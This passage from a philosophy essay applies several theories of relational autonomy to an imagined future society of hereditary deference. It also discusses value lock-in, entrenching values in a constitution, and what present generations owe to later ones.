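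Zwarthoed draws on Raz, who required options varied enough to exercise all the capacities that humans have an innate drive to use, including the body, the senses, the affections and the imagination. She reads this as requiring that anyone who wants to develop these capacities fully should be able to. She then argues that living things probably help people do so in ways that artefacts can't, partly because no human designed them. In one study she cites, students proofread better after time in a nature reserve than after time in a city or relaxing in artificial surroundings. But she acknowledges that such studies compare people with more and less contact with nature in a world where nature still exists, so we can't learn from them how people would develop in a world without it.

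Even if Zwarthoed is right about nature, her argument doesn't show that a fondness for plastic trees would be alien to the people who had it. They would lack one of the conditions of autonomy, as Raz's hounded woman does. But one of them might learn how the real trees disappeared and still love the plastic ones, and Christman would not object to that preference.

Clark (2020), in *Neutrality, nature, and intergenerational justice*, tries to explain what is wrong with leaving such a world to successors without claiming that a life close to nature is better than other lives. She distinguishes making a way of life unpopular from making it impossible. Someone today can still try to live as a samurai, however odd it seems, because she can have the swords made, but nobody can watch birds in a world without any. Clark concludes that liberals who want to stay neutral between ways of life must not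 destroy what some of them require. She also explains how a community might do this gradually, by voting each year to clear one acre of a hundred-acre forest. It would be unlikely ever to restore what it had cleared, and people who grew up with fifty acres would regard fifty as normal.

On Clark's distinction, a society that stopped teaching equality would make it unpopular but not impossible. She says children can revise what they learn and return to an older way of life. Zwarthoed's discussion of seed banks gives a reason to doubt this. If we cut down the trees and kept the seeds, later generations could in principle plant a forest, but someone who had never seen a tree might be less willing to make the effort. The same could be true of someone who had read about equality in an archive but never met anyone who lived by it. Edith argued with friends who disagreed with her, which is different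 from being free to look up their opinions.

### A society of hereditary deference

Imagine a society two hundred years from now with two hereditary classes. Members of the lower class let the upper class decide where they live and what work they do, and they sincerely believe that this is right. One of them, Tamar, absorbed the belief from her parents in early childhood. Her school taught it too, along with the arguments for equality, and encouraged pupils to argue with their teachers. Anyone in her class can stop deferring at any time without penalty, and some of her friends have. Members of her class have the vote, enough to eat, decent housing and good medical care, whether or not they defer.

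The tests were designed for people living now, so the verdicts on Tamar are inferences from the tests' conditions. This includes Nussbaum's verdict, although Zwarthoed cites work that extends her capabilities to future generations. Nussbaum's and Khader's verdicts also concern what people need to live well, not whether they govern themselves.

Tamar's case is much like Edith's. She passes Christman's test if she would keep her belief after considering how she came to hold it, and Westlund's if she answers critics for herself. Stoljar wrote about norms of femininity, but her argument extends naturally to class. If Tamar thinks her birth makes her worth less, Stoljar's verdict on her is as uncertain as on Edith.

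Oshana's verdict is less clear. Tamar could take back control of her life tomorrow, but other people run it for now, and Oshana thought the wife in Hill's example lacked autonomy because she was in fact subservient. Nussbaum would not object as long as Tamar really could live as an equal if she chose. On Khader's definition, Tamar's deference is probably not adaptive, because she formed it in good conditions.

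Enoch asks whether an injustice to Tamar shaped her deference. If the founders of the class system had chosen equality, different couples would have met and Tamar would never have been born, so it is hard to argue that the founders made her worse off. But her parents and teachers could have taught the same child something else. Enoch can therefore look for the injustice in her upbringing, without deciding whether a choice can wrong people who would not exist without it. As with Edith, he would still have to show that teaching her to defer wronged her.

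Now suppose that one fact changes while the others stay as they were.

- The schools hide the alternatives. Tamar never hears that people have lived as equals, and never meets anyone who has left the role.
- The schools are open again, but anyone who leaves the role loses her home and the custody of her children.
- The schools are open and leaving is free, but the hospitals refuse everyone born into the lower class, including those who have left the role. Tamar thinks this is right.

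| Test | As first described | Schools hide alternatives | Leaving brings punishment | Hospitals refuse her class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christman, 2009 | Passes if she would keep the value knowing its history | Unsettled: how would she react without the distortion? | Passes unless fear keeps her from considering a change | No change |
| Stoljar, 2000 | Fails if a false norm is enough; may pass if she could recognise it as false | Probably fails either way: she has no means of seeing that the norm is false | No change | No change |
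| Westlund | Passes if she answers critics for herself | Unsettled: how would she answer questions that nobody asks? | No change | No change |
| Oshana | Unsettled: others run her life, but only while she lets them | Probably fails: she can't use an exit she has never heard of | Fails: she can't take back control without ruinous loss | No change, unless illness makes her dependent |
| Nussbaum | No complaint | Complaint: she can't use imagination and practical reason properly | Complaint: she lacks control over her surroundings | Complaint: she lacks the means to bodily health |
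| Khader | Probably not adaptive: her conditions were good | Adaptive if deference itself is bad for her | Adaptive if deference itself is bad for her | Her acceptance of going without care is probably adaptive |
| Enoch | Falls short if her upbringing wronged her and she hasn't made the value her own | Falls short: the schools wronged her and so shaped what she values | Falls further short only if the threat helped to shape the value | Falls further short only if the refusal helped to shape the value |

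Hiding the alternatives affects every row, though it doesn't make Tamar clearly fail every test. It also does more damage to a whole generation than to one person, because schools that hid every alternative from a generation could remove much of the cultural variety that Westlund relied on as a source of criticism.

Punishment for leaving makes no difference to Westlund's test or to Stoljar's original test, because Tamar's beliefs and her readiness to defend them may be the same as before. Stoljar's later proposal, which considers whether unjust limits on a woman's options explain what she wants, could count against Tamar's autonomy if the threat helps to explain her deference. The punishment is likely to affect the next generation more than Tamar's. If she is already an adult when it begins, it comes too late to form her values. But parents who could lose their children for leaving are unlikely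 to recommend leaving to them, and there will be fewer people around who have left. Punishment may therefore hide the alternatives from children even if the schools stay the same.

The hospitals' refusal of care matters most to Nussbaum and Khader. Even if Tamar died of a curable illness because of it, Christman and Westlund would have no reason to change their verdicts about whether her values are her own.

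### Indoctrination that leaves reflection intact

Suppose that the founders planned Tamar's schooling to keep her class obedient, which nobody did in the first version of the example. They knew that censorship makes people suspicious, so they designed a curriculum that presents every objection to hierarchy with a persuasive reply and rewards pupils for arguing well.

To apply Christman's test, we imagine Tamar learning of the founders' plan. She might be as shaken as the revolutionary who discovers that her cause came from her kidnappers. Or she might admire the founders, as citizens of many countries admire those who wrote their constitutions. If she does, and nothing else distorts her reflection, her deference passes. It also passes Westlund's test, unless Tamar has learned to recite the replies without listening to the objections.

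Critics will say that Edith has been too well indoctrinated to notice. But some schools today also set out to make children believe in equality, and the better ones discuss objections to it and how to answer them. Apart from what they teach, the two curricula may be the same, so the argument from matched processes applies to entire generations. A proceduralist who accepts that Edith is autonomous must also accept that a hereditary class of people like her could be.

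That is harder to accept, because the founders have arranged for millions of people and their children to defer. Proceduralists can object that the founders had no right to plan other people's convictions, but that objection would count equally against planning for people to believe in equality.

### Giving the present a veto

Stoljar could deny that Tamar's deference is autonomous however well Tamar defends it, and Nussbaum could call a hospital policy unacceptable even if every patient accepted it. When these tests are applied to later generations, people from an earlier generation decide which norms are false or which capabilities are essential.

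An educated English couple in 1750 might have believed that wives owe their husbands obedience. If they could see today's marriages, they would find wives who expect an equal say and husbands who think this is fair. Applying a test like Stoljar's in good faith, they might conclude that these people had absorbed a false norm about a wife's duties and could no longer see that it was false. They would take our confident defence of equality as evidence of how thoroughly we had absorbed it.

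Stoljar can answer that her test concerns norms that really are false, so the couple would be misapplying it. That is correct, but we may have convictions as mistaken as theirs, and being born later does not make us better at recognising our own mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the belief that individual autonomy is a basic moral and political value as very much a modern development, which people should at least remember when they use that value to judge their ancestors and successors.

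The couple would misjudge us less if they used Christman's test. They would have to ask whether we would reject our belief in equality if we knew how we had acquired it, and most of us wouldn't. They might claim that our schooling had distorted our judgment, but Christman would require independent evidence that such schooling prevents people from understanding themselves. Enoch's test would protect us less, because the couple could rely on their own view of what parents owe their children to say that our parents wronged us by failing to teach us our duties.

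The judges' values also have histories. In the conference paper *Relational Autonomy and Liberalism in the Era of Globalization*, Choi imagines a society that adopted the ideal of autonomy partly under international pressure. One citizen goes along with the ideal because advanced countries live that way. Another sincerely wants to be independent, but partly because imperialists had disparaged her own traditions as backward, and Choi doubts that she came to identify with the ideal independently. A third knows this history and still endorses the ideal. Choi considers her largely autonomous, but thinks she can't see herself as having helped create the ideal, because it seems to have reached her fully formed from abroad.

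Choi writes about different societies, but similar questions arise between generations. Many people who would pity Tamar learned from parents and teachers to prize independence, and have examined that belief less carefully than she has examined her deference. Their belief may still be correct. But if they say Tamar's deference isn't hers because she inherited it, they must say the same about their own belief in independence. Later generations could also resemble Choi's third citizen if they inherited our ideals in a form they could accept or reject but had no part in changing.

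### Protecting conditions or protecting values

The philosopher William MacAskill worries that some set of values could become permanent. His book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) compares society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) identifies three contentious claims behind this argument: that society is relatively plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that early plasticity tends to be followed by rigidity. MacAskill calls the rigid state lock-in. If he is right, a system like Tamar's could last a very long time once it was locked in.

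In passages quoted in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill says he thinks values would face much less pressure to change if the whole world shared them, so he wants institutions that preserve a plurality of values. He also wants people to make as much moral progress as possible before any values become fixed. Ideally, there would be a "long reflection", a stable period in which people were safe from catastrophe and could debate what matters. Like Christman, MacAskill trusts the process by which people arrive at their values, though he also hopes it will lead to better ones.

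On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked MacAskill whether a long reflection might be dangerous, since if today's values are partly the result of luck, a thousand more years of debate might lose the gains. MacAskill replied that moral change isn't generally random, because good arguments have some influence on what people believe, but he thinks their influence is weak. Someone who is sure that equality is right therefore has a reason to teach it firmly now, since she can't count on later generations to rediscover it.

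A Prospect review of the book suggests protecting what it calls meta-values, such as reason, reflection and empathy, instead of our positions on particular issues. Freyenhagen's example of religious communities that value passivity in decisions shows that this isn't completely neutral. But Tamar's case gives it some support, because hiding the alternatives affected every test, and punishing people for leaving affected or could affect five of the seven. Someone can object to both without deciding whether deference is bad. People who do think it is bad have a further reason to protect open schools and a safe exit, which would help later generations correct any mistakes in what the present one teaches. If the couple in 1750 had been able to make their views of marriage permanent, we would have wanted the same protection.

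The hospital example also supports protecting particular goods, since open schools and a free exit did nothing for Tamar's health. Barry thought present people could know some of what later generations would need without knowing how they would want to live. According to the lecture notes *Brian Barry, Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice*, he included food, clean water, clothing, housing, health care and education among these needs. Securing them limits neutrality only modestly, since hardly any way of life is possible without most of them.

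Equality between the classes is more controversial. In the first version of the example, Tamar has her health, an open education and a way out, so only someone who objects to deference itself will find much left to criticise. Such a critic can teach successors that people are equals because she believes it is true, without claiming that those who come to disagree aren't governing themselves. Even if she did claim this, it wouldn't by itself entitle anyone to override them.

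Present people also cannot protect reflection and exit without passing on some values. Open schools need teachers who want pupils to hear the other side, and people who leave a role need neighbours who will take them in. Present people could preserve such arrangements by writing them into a constitution. The Intergenerational Justice Review (2016) asked in an editorial whether a generation that writes its values into a constitution that is hard to amend deprives later generations of their sovereignty. It suggested that entrenching the values might make no difference if later generations share them. But later generations may share them partly because they grew up under the constitution, as Tamar shares the values of her society's founders.

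What the constitution protects therefore matters. An article that fixed the ranks of the two classes would bind all later generations to one view of how to live, while one that kept the schools open would mainly limit what each generation could do to the next. Suppose Tamar's class voted, sincerely and after long debate, to stop teaching children about equality, and the constitution prevented it. They could reasonably complain that people long dead had overruled them. But their children, who were too young to vote, would have the most at stake in the decision.
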